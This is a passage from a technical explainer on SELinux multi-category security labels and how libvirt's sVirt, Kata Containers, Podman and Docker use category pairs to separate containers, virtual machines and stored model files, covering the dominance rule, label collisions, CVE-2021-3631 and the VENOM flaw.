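# SELinux category labels for isolating containers, virtual machines and AI model checkpoints

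## How SELinux labels and categories decide access

Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux) is a Linux kernel module that allows or denies each access by comparing the label on the requesting process with the label on the file or other object requested. It grew out of work at the US National Security Agency, and Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux enable it by default. Part of each label is a set of numbers called categories, which the kernel can use to separate programs that are otherwise alike, such as two virtual machines on one host or two containers (groups of processes that share the host's kernel but have their own view of its files). If one container breaks out of its own file tree, the kernel still denies it access to the other's files. Customers who share a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs) need the same separation, because their model checkpoints, the files that hold a model's trained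 weights, are on machines that other customers also use.

### Root and the limits of file permissions

Ordinary Linux permissions give each file an owner, a group and a few permission bits. The owner can change the bits at their discretion, so the scheme is called discretionary access control. As an extreme case, Coker notes in *Multi-Category Security in SELinux in Fedora Core 5* that any user can leave a file in the shared /tmp directory with mode 777, which opens it to everyone on the machine. Root, the superuser, bypasses the permission checks, which an introduction to container separation by Red Hat engineers lists among the weaknesses of the standard model.

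Permission bits cannot separate two processes that both run as root, as processes in containers often do. Container A normally cannot see container B's files because the kernel gives each container its own file tree. If a bug in the container runtime (the software that creates containers) gives A a path into the host's directories, the permission bits are the next barrier, and root can bypass them. Some runtimes can map root inside the container to an ordinary user outside, which helps, but many installations do not use this option.

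Mandatory access control adds a second check that neither the owner nor root can waive. James Morris, an SELinux developer, wrote that an administrator manages the policy and that users and applications cannot override it, in an introduction quoted in LWN's *A Brief Introduction to Multi-Category Security (MCS)* (2005). The SELinux check uses only labels, so the result does not depend on which Linux user started a program. The kernel runs this check after the ordinary permissions have allowed the access, so SELinux can restrict access further but cannot grant any that the permission bits deny.

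### The fields of a label

A running container might have this label, which SELinux documentation also calls a context:

`system_u:system_r:container_t:s0:c940,c967`

The label `system_u:system_r:container_t:s0:c940,c967` has four fields, and the colon inside the last one often causes confusion. The first field, `system_u`, is an SELinux user. This differs from a Linux account, and many accounts can map to one SELinux user. The second, `system_r`, is a role, which limits the types a process may take on. Files all have the placeholder role `object_r`. The third, `container_t`, is the type, and most SELinux rules concern only types. The fourth, `s0:c940,c967`, is the level, made up of a sensitivity, `s0`, and a set of categories, 940 and 967. The password file `/etc/passwd` has the label `system_u:object_r:passwd_file_t:s0`, whose level has no categories.

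In a label, a comma separates individual categories and a full stop marks a consecutive run, so `c0.c3` means c0, c1, c2 and c3. A process can also have a range of two levels joined by a hyphen. In `s0-s0:c0.c1023`, the low level is `s0` with no categories and the high level is `s0` with all 1,024. Containers usually have a single level, which serves as both the low and the high level.

### Type enforcement and the gap it leaves

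Type enforcement is the part of the policy that lists which process types may do what to which object types. SELinux denies whatever no rule allows. A rule from the Red Hat introduction reads:

`allow container_t container_file_t:file { getattr open read write append ioctl lock };`

The rule allows any process of type `container_t` to perform the listed operations on any file of type `container_file_t`. It contains no path, program name or user.

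Daniel Walsh of Red Hat, who wrote the first SELinux policy for containers, explains in a post for the company that all container processes run as `container_t` and all container content has the type `container_file_t`. A process that breaks out of its container and tries to write in /usr, /root or /var fails, unless someone has given the files there the container type. The policy does let containers read and execute files in /usr, so that users can mount the host's programs into a container. It therefore protects the host's system directories mainly against tampering.

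The same rules do not protect one container from another. Both run as `container_t` and keep their data in `container_file_t`, and the rule above lets any process of the first type access any file of the second. Giving each container its own type would separate them, but every new container would then need a policy change. In *MCS*, a 2006 design paper, Coker found this inconvenient for anyone who wanted two isolated copies of one program. He proposed starting the copies with different categories, one at `s0:c200` and the other at `s0:c201`, so that neither could read or write files the other created. This required no policy change. Container tools now automatically give each container its own categories and put the same ones on its files.

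The use of categories at a single sensitivity, to separate processes of the same type, has the name multi-category security, or MCS.

### The dominance rule

A process may use a file if its level *dominates* the file's level. The general definition, in the SELinux Notebook as revised by Haines (2020), in *[PATCH] mls_mcs.md*, has two conditions: the sensitivity of the first level is equal to or higher than that of the second, and its categories are the same set or a superset. MCS has only one sensitivity, so the first condition always holds and set inclusion decides. If C(p) is the set of categories of the process and C(f) that of the file, the rule is

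C(f) ⊆ C(p).

The table shows each case, assuming that type enforcement already permits the access and that the category rule applies to the process's type.

| Process | File | Relation of the two sets | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| `s0:c1,c2` | `s0:c1,c2` | Equal | Allowed |
| `s0:c1,c2` | `s0:c1` | File's set is a subset | Allowed |
| `s0:c1` | `s0:c1,c2` | Process lacks c2 | Denied |
| `s0:c1,c2` | `s0:c2,c3` | Overlap in c2 only | Denied |
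| `s0:c1,c2` | `s0:c3,c4` | Nothing in common | Denied |
| `s0:c1,c2` | `s0` | Empty set, a subset of every set | Allowed |
| `s0` | `s0:c1,c2` | Process has no categories | Denied |
| `s0:c0.c1023` | Any MCS label | Process has every category | Allowed |
| `s0:c1,c2` | `s0:c0.c1023` | Process lacks 1,022 of them | Denied |

When two category sets share some categories but neither contains the other, their levels are *incomparable*, and the kernel refuses both reading and writing.

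SELinux lets any container read and write a `container_file_t` file at plain `s0`, which has no categories. Tools use this deliberately to share a directory between containers. Popular accounts often give a simpler rule. The SELinux colouring book from Red Hat (2020), for example, says that the labels of process and file must "match exactly". This holds for a container and its private files but not for files without categories, so an administrator who relies on it could leave data open to every container by accident.

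An SELinux label can have "zero or more" categories, according to Haines's text, and whoever writes the policy decides how many categories the system has. Test versions in September 2005 had 128, Fedora Core 5 had 256 and Fedora Core 6 had 1,024. The kernel does not limit a label to two categories, but the tools pick two at random for each virtual machine or container. With 1,024 categories, there are 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 possible pairs, compared with 1,024 possible labels if each had a single category.

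Giving each container a pair of categories provides more distinct labels than giving it just one, and also prevents one container's categories from including all of another's. Two different sets of the same size can never contain one another, so neither of two containers with different pairs has all the categories needed to read the other's files. If a tool gave one container `c1` and its neighbour `c1,c2`, the neighbour could read everything the first one owned. Anyone who assigns labels by hand has to watch for this.

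### A labelling scheme for office documents

MCS was originally meant to let users label their own files. Walsh (2005), in *Introducing Multi-Category Security (MCS) SELinux policy in Rawhide*, announced the feature on 15 September 2005 to testers of Rawhide, the development version of Red Hat's Fedora distribution, and called it "a discretionary labeling mechanism". An administrator would define the categories and decide which users had them. Users would then put labels such as "Company Confidential" or "Patient Records" on their files, and might later see the label on every printed page. Red Hat's *Getting Started with Multi-Category Security (MCS)*, in the manual for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5, adds a home example in which someone labels personal files "Private" and the machine's web server can never read them because it lacks that category. A translation file mapped the category names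 to numbers such as `s0:c0`, and the kernel compared only the numbers.

SELinux's category mechanism came from multilevel security (MLS), an older and stricter scheme for military and intelligence users, who rank documents as unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret and divide each rank further by project. MLS follows the Bell-LaPadula model, which forbids a process to read data ranked above its clearance ("read up") or to write data into a file ranked below its own level ("write down"). Writing down is forbidden because it would expose secrets to people without clearance. This rule matters most when the program itself is hostile. A trojan horse that a cleared user runs by mistake can read a secret but can't copy it into a lower-ranked file.

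Coker gives two reasons for not offering MLS to everyone. Many Unix programs open a file for both reading and writing when they need only one, and they fail under a system that treats the two differently. Training ordinary users and administrators seemed even harder. MCS therefore kept only one rank, `s0`, and replaced the two prohibitions with a single dominance test for both reading and writing. More categories always mean more access, as Unix users expect of a privilege, whereas a higher clearance under MLS takes away the right to write to lower files. Coker insisted that MCS was "not a cut-down MLS policy" but a different one built from the same kernel features. Smalley (2005), of the National Security Agency, agreed in a mailing-list reply that month, calling MCS "effectively a discretionary model" whose only mandatory part was the administrator's decision about who had which categories.

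Morris (2005), writing to the same list, hoped for Multi-Category Security (MCS) to become the default in Fedora Core 5 "and for nobody to notice" it until they used a label. According to Red Hat's current manual, *Using Multi-Category Security (MCS) for data confidentiality*, the standard policy configures MCS only for containers, virtual machines, OpenShift (Red Hat's Kubernetes product), a sandbox tool and network labels. An administrator who wants it for human users must add a rule.

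Today's automatic use of categories does not closely resemble either earlier use, although Coker's 2006 paper did list corporate documents and then separate instances of one program as possible uses. The category numbers have no meaning, nobody chooses them for a particular document, and a container's users need not know about them. According to the Gentoo Wiki's *SELinux Multi-Category Security*, the application that starts the process has to set the categories, and the kernel only enforces them.

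### Copying into a less restricted file

MCS has no rule against writing down, meaning writing to a file that has fewer categories than the process. In Coker's example, a process with categories c0 and c1 can read a file at c0 and write its contents to a file at c1, which a different group of people can read. He thought this acceptable outside the military, since an employer who trusts somebody with both kinds of data will usually trust them not to mix the two. Where even accidental leaks mattered, his solution was never to give one process both categories.

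Container tools happen to follow that remedy, because each container has only its own pair of categories. However, a container at `s0:c1,c2` can still read its private files and write their contents into a container file at plain `s0`, which has no categories, if it has a path to one. Every other container with a path to that file can then read those contents.

The container policy in openSUSE's source repository lets a container process change the labels of `container_file_t` files, and the category rule requires only that the process dominate both the old label and the new one. Plain `s0` meets that requirement, so as far as these rules go, a process inside a container can strip the categories from its own files without copying them. Categories therefore protect a container's data from other containers, which cannot read it in the first place, but do little against hostile code inside the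 container that owns the data.

*Making MCS mandatory* (Coker, 2006) proposed a stricter rule, under which a process could write to a file only if the file's level included all the categories of the process's low level. A container's low and high levels are the same, so under that rule a container at `s0:c1,c2` could not have written to an `s0` file. The file rules in the current Reference Policy, the common source that Linux distributions adapt, do not include this requirement.

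### What the current policy constrains

Gentoo's copy of the Reference Policy, from late 2025, shows the rule in the form the kernel applies. Nearly every line has the same condition:

`(( h1 dom h2 ) or ( t1 != mcs_constrained_type ))`

Here `h1` is the high level of the process, `h2` is the high level of the object and `t1` is the type of the process. The first half of the rule tests whether `h1` dominates `h2`. According to a comment in the source, the rule uses the high level so that processes can always run at `s0` and still use the categories in their clearance. New files take their categories from the low level of the process, so a container with `s0:c1,c2` as both its low and high level creates files with those same two categories.

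For files, the condition covers opening, reading, writing, appending, creating, deleting, renaming, relabelling and executing. For directories, it also covers searching them and adding or removing entries. The source deliberately omits `getattr`, which returns a file's size, owner and dates. A container could learn these details about a neighbour's file, but only if it can reach the file without searching a directory that has the neighbour's categories.

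The dominance rule covers more than file access. Coker wrote that in Fedora Core 5, MCS controlled only file access and the debugging interface ptrace, so cooperating processes could pass data through sockets or pipes. The current source also applies dominance to signals between processes, connections to another process's Unix socket, the kernel's key store and shared memory. A container that escapes its file tree still cannot kill another container's processes or attach a debugger to them.

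The second half of the condition is a large exemption. If the type of the process lacks the attribute `mcs_constrained_type`, SELinux does not check its categories, so the process may use objects with any categories, subject to type enforcement. Gary Tierney explained to Danti (2018) that CentOS 6 treated every type as constrained, while CentOS 7 checked only types with the attribute. The Reference Policy adopted this approach when Groombridge (2021), in *[PATCH 0/7] mcs, various*, brought over Fedora's version and removed an older set of exemptions that had confused people.

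The change can still surprise administrators. Rosic (2015), in *MCS labels not being enforced*, lost a lot of time because he had assigned categories to users and expected the kernel to enforce them. Walsh replied with a list of the thirteen constrained types on his system. Nearly all were for virtual machines, containers and sandboxes, and none was an ordinary user type.

In the container policy, `container_t` has the attribute, and so does any type created with the standard container template. The exempt types are powerful, and version 2.230.0 of the policy, which openSUSE packaged in April 2024, makes three of them unconfined: `container_runtime_t` for the runtime, `kubelet_t` for the agent that manages containers on each Kubernetes machine, and `spc_t` for privileged containers, which run with most confinement removed. The runtime and the agent need that freedom to prepare files for every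 container on the host. An attacker who controls a process with any of these types can read every container's files, whatever their categories.

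## sVirt and the labelling of virtual machines

sVirt is the feature of libvirt that gives each virtual machine and its disk images a matching category label. libvirt is a library and background service (`libvirtd`) for starting and managing virtual machines on Linux, and sVirt first appeared in Fedora 11, in 2009. libvirt picks the categories whenever a machine starts.

### What an attacker gains by taking over QEMU

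A virtual machine, or guest, on a Linux host usually relies on KVM and QEMU. KVM, a part of the kernel, runs the guest's code on the processor, and QEMU imitates the rest of the computer, such as its disks, network cards and floppy drive. Each guest has its own QEMU process, which the host treats like any other process. The guest constantly sends commands to the imitated devices, and if the code for one of them has a bug, a hostile guest may be able to overwrite part of QEMU's memory and run its own code in the QEMU process. QEMU's security documentation calls this escaping the virtual machine.

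The attacker then has all the rights of that QEMU process. Edge (2009), in *LinuxCon*, reported from a talk by Walsh that guests on a host typically all run as the same Linux user. File permissions therefore do not stop one QEMU process from opening another guest's disk. Fedora 12 ran guests under a dedicated account, `qemu`, which limited the damage to the host but left every guest's disk open to that account. A reader of Edge's article asked why each virtual machine did not get its own user. Daniel Berrangé, a Red Hat engineer who worked on sVirt, answered that somebody could write a libvirt driver to do that.

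SELinux had already failed to contain one such escape. Berrangé recalled on the libvirt mailing list (2010) that in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5, the Xen hypervisor's management process and all its QEMU processes ran with one type, `xend_t`. Walsh (2009), in *Secure Virtualization Using SELinux (sVirt)*, admitted that this policy put convenience before security. The policy originally required administrators to label every disk volume that Xen used. Xen's developers thought this too difficult, and there was no time to automate it, so Walsh let `xend_t` read and write every fixed disk on the host. A published attack on Xen then bypassed SELinux by writing to the physical disk.

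KVM's first SELinux policy, from about 2006, kept a compromised guest away from the host's files, but it did not protect guests from each other because they all had the same label, as did their disk images. Berrangé (2011), in *RFC*, considered this a step back from separate physical servers, where taking over one machine gave no direct access to another's disks. Morris proposed distinct labels in August 2008, in the *sVirt* thread on libvirt's mailing list, and libvirt 0.6.1 included them in March 2009. Walsh and the other developers used categories, which few people were using for anything else, so that all machines could keep a single type, `svirt_t`.

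### From start to shutdown

The source file libvirt's *security selinux*, in a copy from early 2025, contains the whole procedure. libvirt first reads its own daemon's label to find out which categories it can assign, which is normally c0 to c1023. It draws two numbers from that range, and draws again if they are equal or if another machine already has the pair. Suppose it gets 87 and 520. It then builds one label for the QEMU process and one for the machine's files:

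`system_u:system_r:svirt_t:s0:c87,c520`

`system_u:object_r:svirt_image_t:s0:c87,c520`

Before it starts QEMU, libvirt writes the second label on the machine's own disk images and on any USB or PCI devices the machine will control. It saves each disk image's old label and a count of the machines using the image in the file's extended attributes, which are metadata that the file system keeps with the file. If another running machine is using the image under a different label, libvirt reports an error and leaves the label unchanged. The process label takes effect the moment QEMU starts, so QEMU never runs without it.

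When the machine shuts down, libvirt puts the old label back and frees the pair for reuse. If it has no record of the old label, it looks up the default in the SELinux policy. The labels, as Red Hat's *sVirt Labeling* lists them, are these:

| Object | Type and level | Machines that may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Running QEMU process | `svirt_t:s0:c87,c520` | |
| Its own disk or device | `svirt_image_t:s0:c87,c520` | Only this one |
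| Shared writable disk | `svirt_image_t:s0` | All, for reading and writing |
| Shared read-only disk | `svirt_content_t:s0` | All, for reading |
| Disk of a stopped machine | `virt_content_t:s0` | None |

The last label has no categories, so every machine's label dominates it. Type enforcement protects the disk instead, because no rule lets `svirt_t` read that type.

Fedora's feature page for sVirt includes a simple test. An administrator changes the level of a running machine's image to `s0:c1`, and QEMU, which does not have that category, starts getting "permission denied" errors on its own disk.

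### Shared and read-only disks

Read-only disks include installation discs and backing images (base images that several machines start from, each writing its changes to a separate file). libvirt gives these disks a label without categories, and the label's type prevents writing. Every guest on the host may read them, so this works well for a public operating system image but is less suitable for a base image that contains a customer's data.

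A shared writable disk is more exposed. If two machines in a database cluster share a disk, its plain `s0` label lets every other guest on the host write to it, as far as SELinux is concerned. An administrator can share the disk more narrowly by setting a label for it, an option described in Red Hat's *Security Label*. For example, the two machines could have the pairs `c1,c5` and `c2,c5`, and the disk only `c5`. But under the dominance rule, any other machine with `c5` in its pair could also open the disk, and libvirt does not exclude `c5` when it assigns pairs.

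libvirt does not restore the labels of shared or read-only disks at shutdown. Another machine may still need them, perhaps on a different host where libvirt cannot see it. These disks therefore stay open to all guests after the machines that shared them have stopped.

The 2025 source also puts the read-only label on saved-state files, which hold the memory of a suspended machine. That memory may include passwords and encryption keys. Categories do not prevent other guests from reading the file while it has this label.

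Some file systems cannot store labels. If libvirt cannot label a disk for this reason, it carries on without the label. The guest can then use the disk only if the administrator has allowed this in another way, for instance with the SELinux setting `virt_use_nfs`, which lets virtual machines in general use network file systems. Because the disk has no categories of its own, sVirt does not separate guests' files on such a file system.

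### Dynamic and static labels

By default, labels are dynamic, and a machine gets a new pair of categories each time it starts. An administrator can instead write a static label into the machine's configuration to give it the same categories every time. With a static label, libvirt relabels the machine's files only if the configuration also has `relabel='yes'`. Otherwise, the administrator must label them to match. The administrator can also choose only the type and let libvirt add a random pair, or set the label type to `none`, which turns the confinement off.

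Static labels suit sites that use multilevel security, where the level has a meaning. However, libvirt adds only dynamic category pairs to its list of pairs in use, so it can give a new machine a pair that an administrator has already assigned to another. At each start, the chance of matching a given static pair is about 1 in 523,776, and the administrator would get no warning.

Automatic labelling can also deny a machine access it needs. Elghoul (2026), in *fix*, reported such a bug in August 2026. It affects PCI passthrough, which gives a guest direct control of a physical card. On hosts that use the kernel's iommufd interface for passthrough, all such guests share the device file `/dev/iommu`, but libvirt labels it with only one guest's categories. With two of these guests running, Elghoul repeatedly saw transfers between the cards and the guests' memory fail. The file still had the label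 `svirt_image_t:s0:c614,c980` after every guest had stopped. Elghoul proposed removing the categories from the file, while another developer, Martin Kletzander, preferred a new SELinux setting that would let guests use the device under its normal label.

### How likely two machines are to get the same pair

Two machines with the same pair can read and write each other's disks. Since no pair dominates a different one, exact duplicates among the 523,776 possible pairs are the only danger. If a tool drew pairs at random without checking for duplicates, the chance of at least one among *n* machines would be

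P(*n*) = 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)(1 − 2/*N*) … (1 − (*n* − 1)/*N*) ≈ 1 − e^(−*n*(*n* − 1)/2*N*), where *N* = 523,776.

This is the birthday problem, in which duplicates become likely long before the supply of pairs runs out.

| Machines | Chance that any two share a pair | Chance that one particular machine shares its pair |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 0.19% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 1.9% |

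The chance in the middle column passes 50% at about 850 machines. An attacker who has taken over one guest has the much lower chance in the last column, but can raise it by restarting the guest, since each start draws a new pair.

libvirt removes this risk on a single host. Its function `virSecuritySELinuxMCSFind` looks up each pair it draws in the list of used ones and tries again until it finds a free one. The list exists only in the daemon's memory. If the daemon restarts while machines are running, it reads the labels of their QEMU processes and adds their pairs back.

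Until 2021, this check missed labels with a single category, such as `s0:c117`, which libvirt issued when it drew the same number twice. The label passed because no other machine had exactly the same one, but a machine at `s0:c117,c720` dominated it and could use the files of the machine at `s0:c117`. Berrangé explained the problem in *security*, the patch that made libvirt discard equal numbers. The flaw, CVE-2021-3631, has a medium severity score of 6.3 out of 10 in OSV's *CVE-2021-3631* (2022). It affected every version of libvirt in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2021-3631*.

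The bug was more likely to expose a disk than the duplicates libvirt checked for. The two numbers match in one in 1,024 starts, and any other machine then has about a 2 in 1,024 chance of having that category in its pair. With 100 machines, the chance that at least one can open another's disk is about 1.7%. It would have been 0.9% if libvirt had drawn two different numbers each time and never checked for duplicates.

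### Shared storage and live migration

Each host has its own list of used pairs, so two hosts can assign the same pair. This does not matter while the hosts store their disk images separately. If they share a network volume that stores labels, a guest that escapes on one host may be able to open the disk of a guest with the same pair on another. For 20 hosts with 50 machines each, the formula gives about a 60% chance that at least one pair occurs on two hosts. *sVirt Labeling* describes such duplicates as a potential vulnerability and gives two remedies. Each host can have its own network volume, but then a machine's disk must be copied whenever the machine moves, or the administrator can assign static labels.

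Live migration, which moves a running machine to another host, causes the opposite problem. During the migration, the machine has a QEMU process on each host. The hosts choose labels independently, so the two processes will probably have different category pairs, but both need the same disk image. If the image is on a block device, each host keeps its own label for the device file, so there is no conflict. If the image is on a file system that shows the same labels to both hosts, one process lacks the categories to open it. libvirt's *drvqemu.rst*, from the documentation for version 11.9 (2025), names Ceph and CIFS as file systems where this may block migration, and recommends static labels. After a migration on shared storage, the old host leaves the image's label unchanged so that the machine on the new host keeps its access.

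In 2011, Berrangé proposed a shared register of the labels in use. Its simplest form would have been a network directory with one file per category, and a host would have locked a category's file before using that category. In the 2025 source code, each host's daemon still keeps its own list in memory. On a cluster with shared storage, the administrator or the cluster's management software therefore has to make sure labels are unique.

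### The VENOM flaw

VENOM, a serious QEMU flaw that became public on 13 May 2015, was in the code that emulates a floppy disk controller. Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike found it. *VENOM, don't get bitten* (Matousek, 2015) explains that QEMU stored the bytes of each floppy command in a fixed-size buffer and was supposed to return to the start of the buffer after the command. For certain commands it did so late or not at all, so a guest could keep sending bytes and write values of its choice past the end of the buffer. Every x86 guest had the controller, even one without a floppy drive, and nobody could remove it.

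That year, Matousek of Red Hat wrote that sVirt and seccomp, a kernel filter on the system calls a process can make, "might mitigate" a successful attack. Berrangé was more confident on a Fedora mailing list (2015). He wrote that an attacker could crash their own guest, but to take over the host or another guest they would need either a second, independent flaw to get past SELinux or a way to trick libvirt through its control connection to QEMU. In his opinion, sVirt was "good anti-venom". HP told customers of its Helion OpenStack product, in a notice reproduced in CIRCL's *VAR-201505-0417*, that sVirt and AppArmor policies "significantly reduced" an attacker's ability to move on from a compromised guest.

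None of them reported a test, and their statements were predictions from the design of the policy. Matousek believed that an attacker could run code through the flaw but had not yet seen a working example, and Red Hat's *VENOM* mentions no known exploit. The prediction is well founded for other guests' private disks, because a QEMU process keeps its label whatever code it runs, and the kernel would check that label whenever the process tried to open a file.

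The prediction does not cover flaws in the host's kernel, which an attacker could use to switch SELinux off. In a 2009 comment on Edge's article, a reader argued that anyone who escaped a virtual machine had probably done so through a kernel bug. Berrangé replied that the known Xen flaws were split fairly evenly between the hypervisor or host kernel and QEMU's emulated devices, and that sVirt protected only against the second group. VENOM belonged to that group. The control connection is also a weak point, because libvirtd, at its other end, ran with almost no confinement when Berrangé described it in 2011.

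### libvirt's AppArmor driver

libvirt can also confine guests with AppArmor, another mandatory access control module in the Linux kernel. AppArmor rules name files by their path and do not use labels. When a machine starts, a helper program, `virt-aa-helper`, writes a profile for it that lists the disks, log files and other files it needs. The profile's name contains the machine's UUID, a long identifier that libvirt assigns to each machine. libvirt switches to this profile just before it starts QEMU, which then cannot open anything outside the list.

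This avoids several of the problems above. libvirt does not have to change the disk image, so the image can be on a file system that cannot store labels. There are no category pairs to run out or collide. Two machines can share a writable disk without opening it to all the others, because the path appears only in their two profiles. On migration, the new host can write its own profile without affecting the old one.

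The main disadvantage of the AppArmor version of sVirt is that it identifies files by path. A file on Linux can have several names and can also be moved, as a commenter pointed out in the 2009 LWN discussion. An SELinux label is attached to the file itself, so it still applies if a process reaches the file by an unexpected route, as often happens in an escape. The AppArmor version also works only if libvirtd's own profile was loaded when libvirtd started, and otherwise the guests have no protection from one another.

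### Kata Containers and container_kvm_t

Kata Containers runs each container in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. On the host, the virtual machine appears as a process, usually QEMU, alongside `virtiofsd`, a daemon that gives the machine access to host directories. The processes inside the container are not visible there. A hostile process in the container can attack the host through a flaw in either program, much as VENOM would have allowed.

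Container runtimes start these machines without libvirt, so the machines needed their own label. Walsh explains in his post for Red Hat that the ordinary type, `container_t`, was too restrictive. QEMU has to use network tunnelling devices and create files in the host's `/run` directory, and `virtiofsd` has to mount file systems. Adding these permissions to `container_t` would have given them to every container on the host, so Walsh wrote a separate type, `container_kvm_t`, for QEMU and `virtiofsd`. The container runtimes Podman and CRI-O can choose between the two types depending on whether the container runs in a virtual machine.

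Kata at first tried to apply the SELinux label inside the virtual machine, where most installations do not enable SELinux. Walsh got the project to label the QEMU process on the host instead. SELinux on the host therefore confines the virtual machine as a whole but does not separate the processes inside it.

Each Kata machine gets its own pair of categories, as under libvirt, but its files on the host have the same type as those of ordinary containers, `container_file_t`. Walsh chose this type so that both kinds of container could share data. As a result, only the categories, not type enforcement, keep each kind of container out of the other's files, so the runtime must not give the same pair to a Kata machine and an ordinary container.

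## Podman, Docker and GNOME's build runners

Ordinary containers get their categories in much the same way as libvirt's virtual machines. Docker, the program that made containers popular, and Podman, a Red Hat alternative that accepts nearly the same commands, can give each new container a random pair of categories. The code that picks the pair comes from a library that Walsh contributed to the Open Container Initiative, which maintains standards for container software. Giving each container its own pair works well unless several containers work on the same files, which caused trouble for the desktop project GNOME on the machines that build its software.

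### Choosing and keeping a pair

Debian's *selinux_linux.go*, a copy of the library's source, contains the procedure. A function named `uniqMcs` draws a pair and checks it against a list of used ones, much as libvirt does. A second function, `addMcs`, puts the pair into two labels, one for the container's processes and one for its files:

`system_u:system_r:container_t:s0:c20,c540`

`system_u:object_r:container_file_t:s0:c20,c540`

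Containers that run inside a small virtual machine get a different process type, but their category pairs come from the same function and the same list.

libvirt gives a virtual machine a new pair at every start, whereas a container keeps its pair until somebody deletes it. Walsh (2018), in *Understanding SELinux labels for container runtimes*, explains that the runtime records the label along with the container's other settings and uses it again after a stop. When a runtime starts, it also reads the labels of all existing containers and reserves their pairs.

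Upgrading a program usually means deleting its container and creating another from a newer image. The new container gets a new random pair of categories, so it cannot open the data the old one left on disk until someone relabels the data or starts the new container with the old categories.

Deleting a container frees its category pair even if its data remains, so a later container may draw the same pair and gain access to that data. If a host has data left from 1,000 deleted containers, all with different pairs, each new container has about a 1 in 524 chance of drawing one of their pairs. Walsh recommends running `restorecon -rF` on directories holding leftover data to restore a default label that containers cannot use.

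Podman, CRI-O and the image-building tool Buildah share one record of used category pairs. Docker keeps its own record, so Docker and Podman can issue the same pair on one host, and Walsh advises against running them side by side. Virtual machines run by libvirt can safely have the same pairs as containers because their SELinux types differ.

### Image layers have no categories

A container starts from an image, a set of read-only layers containing a program and the libraries it needs. The runtime stores each layer once and shares it among the containers that use it. Each container also has a private layer for its own changes. The runtime combines these layers into a single file tree and, as Red Hat's engineers describe, gives that tree the container's own label.

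On the host, the stored layers have a different label, which is `container_ro_file_t:s0` in openSUSE's copy of the container policy. The type lets containers read and run the files but not change them. The level has no categories, so every container's label dominates it. Otherwise, the runtime would need a separate copy of the layers for each container.

The drawback is that a container that escapes its file tree can read every other container's image. This matters little for a public Fedora image, but if a customer builds a password, private source code or a model's weights into an image, categories do not stop other customers' escaped containers on the same machine from reading them. openSUSE's manual page for the policy, *container_selinux*, lists the same read-only type for the directory where RamaLama, a tool for running AI models in containers, stores its models. Confidential files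 are safer in a volume with the container's own label.

### Options for volumes

A volume is a directory that the runtime makes available inside a container and that can outlast the container. By default, Podman does not change the labels on a host directory, according to the Podman manual that Arch Linux publishes. Most host directories have types that containers may not use, so a container that mounts one gets "permission denied" errors until the user chooses one of several options. *My advice on SELinux container labeling* (Walsh, 2025) compares these options, assuming that every protection except SELinux has failed.

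| Option | Label on the volume | Access under SELinux | Walsh's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| `:Z` | `container_file_t` with the container's pair | This container | Use it if no other container needs the volume |
| `:z` | `container_file_t:s0` | Every container | Use it to share a volume |
| `:Z` and the same `label=level:` for several containers | `container_file_t` with the chosen level | The containers with that level | Consider it for very sensitive shared data |
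| `label=type:` with a custom type | Unchanged | Whatever the custom type allows | Use it for host directories such as `/var/log` |
| `label=disable` | Unchanged | Any file the container's Linux user may access | Use it rarely |

With `:Z`, the only container files that an escaped container can reach are those in its own volume and those at plain `s0`. With `:z`, two containers can share a volume, but any other container that escapes can also read and change it. Walsh still prefers `:z` for most sharing because it is simple.

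Starting two containers with the same SELinux level keeps other containers out of their shared volume, but SELinux then no longer separates the two from each other. If a process escapes from one, it may be able to attach a debugger to the other's processes and read their memory. This may be acceptable for a web server and its database, since one already handles the other's data.

Both relabelling options rewrite the label of every file in the volume, which can take a long time if there are millions. Relabelling system directories can also break host services. For example, mounting `/var/log` with `:Z` may stop them from writing their logs. Debian's copy of the library therefore will not relabel 24 system paths, including `/etc`, `/home` and `/var/log`, or the user's home directory. But it checks only for exact paths, so it would still relabel `/var/log/httpd` or a user's `.ssh` directory.

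For directories that host programs also use, Walsh recommends Udica, a tool that reads a container's configuration and writes a policy for it. For example, a container that analyses logs can then run under a type that allows it to read log files but otherwise keeps the usual restrictions. This leaves the host's labels unchanged but takes more work than the other options.

The option `label=disable` gives the container the type `spc_t`, which the category rule does not constrain. Podman applies it automatically to containers started with `--privileged`, `--pid=host` or `--ipc=host`. If such a container runs as root on the host and escapes, SELinux does not stop it from reading any file there. If an ordinary user started the container and it escapes, it can read everything that user can, including the keys in `$HOME/.ssh`. The option is common for containers that use GPUs.

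The SELinux policy allows a container to remove the categories from its files, but according to the Arch Linux manual, Podman prevents containers from setting any labels unless the user starts them with `label=nested`.

### Docker needs SELinux switched on

Docker supports SELinux labels but does not use them by default. An administrator has to start its background service with `--selinux-enabled` or put the equivalent setting in its configuration file. Walsh calls the default "a big mistake". It is easy to miss because SELinux can be enforcing its policy on the host while Docker's containers run without separate labels. When the support is on, `docker info` lists `selinux` among the security options.

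Many Docker hosts run Ubuntu or Debian, which use AppArmor instead of SELinux. libvirt writes a separate AppArmor profile for each virtual machine, but Docker applies the same profile, `docker-default`, to every container unless the user chooses another. In October 2016, Sam Ghods asked on the AppArmor mailing list whether moving from SELinux to this profile would still keep one container out of another's files. In *How extensively does AppArmor lock down Docker containers?*, Johansen (2016) said he thought it would not, though he warned that he did not know Docker's use of AppArmor well. Jamie Strandboge of Canonical, Ubuntu's developer, explained in the same thread that the profile protects the host, but AppArmor cannot tell containers apart because they all have the same profile.

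Frazelle (2016), who had worked on Docker, confirmed this and thought it would be easy to load a copy of the profile under a new name for each container. But Frazelle doubted the benefit, because a process that broke out would bypass AppArmor as well. That is true of an attack that takes over the kernel, but many escapes use a bug in the runtime, and the escaped process may then keep its profile or label. To separate containers' files, each copy would also need its own container's paths, as in libvirt's profiles.

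Docker's documentation from September 2026 still describes one default AppArmor profile. Since version 29.8, administrators can generate it from their own template, but Docker fills in the template when its service starts rather than for each container. A site that needs AppArmor to separate tenants' files has to write a profile for each tenant and select it with `--security-opt`.

### Two containers, one build directory

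GNOME's runners are the machines that build and test its software whenever a developer submits a change. They use GitLab Runner, which fetches jobs from a GitLab server and runs them in containers. GNOME runs these containers using Podman on Fedora, with SELinux in enforcing mode.

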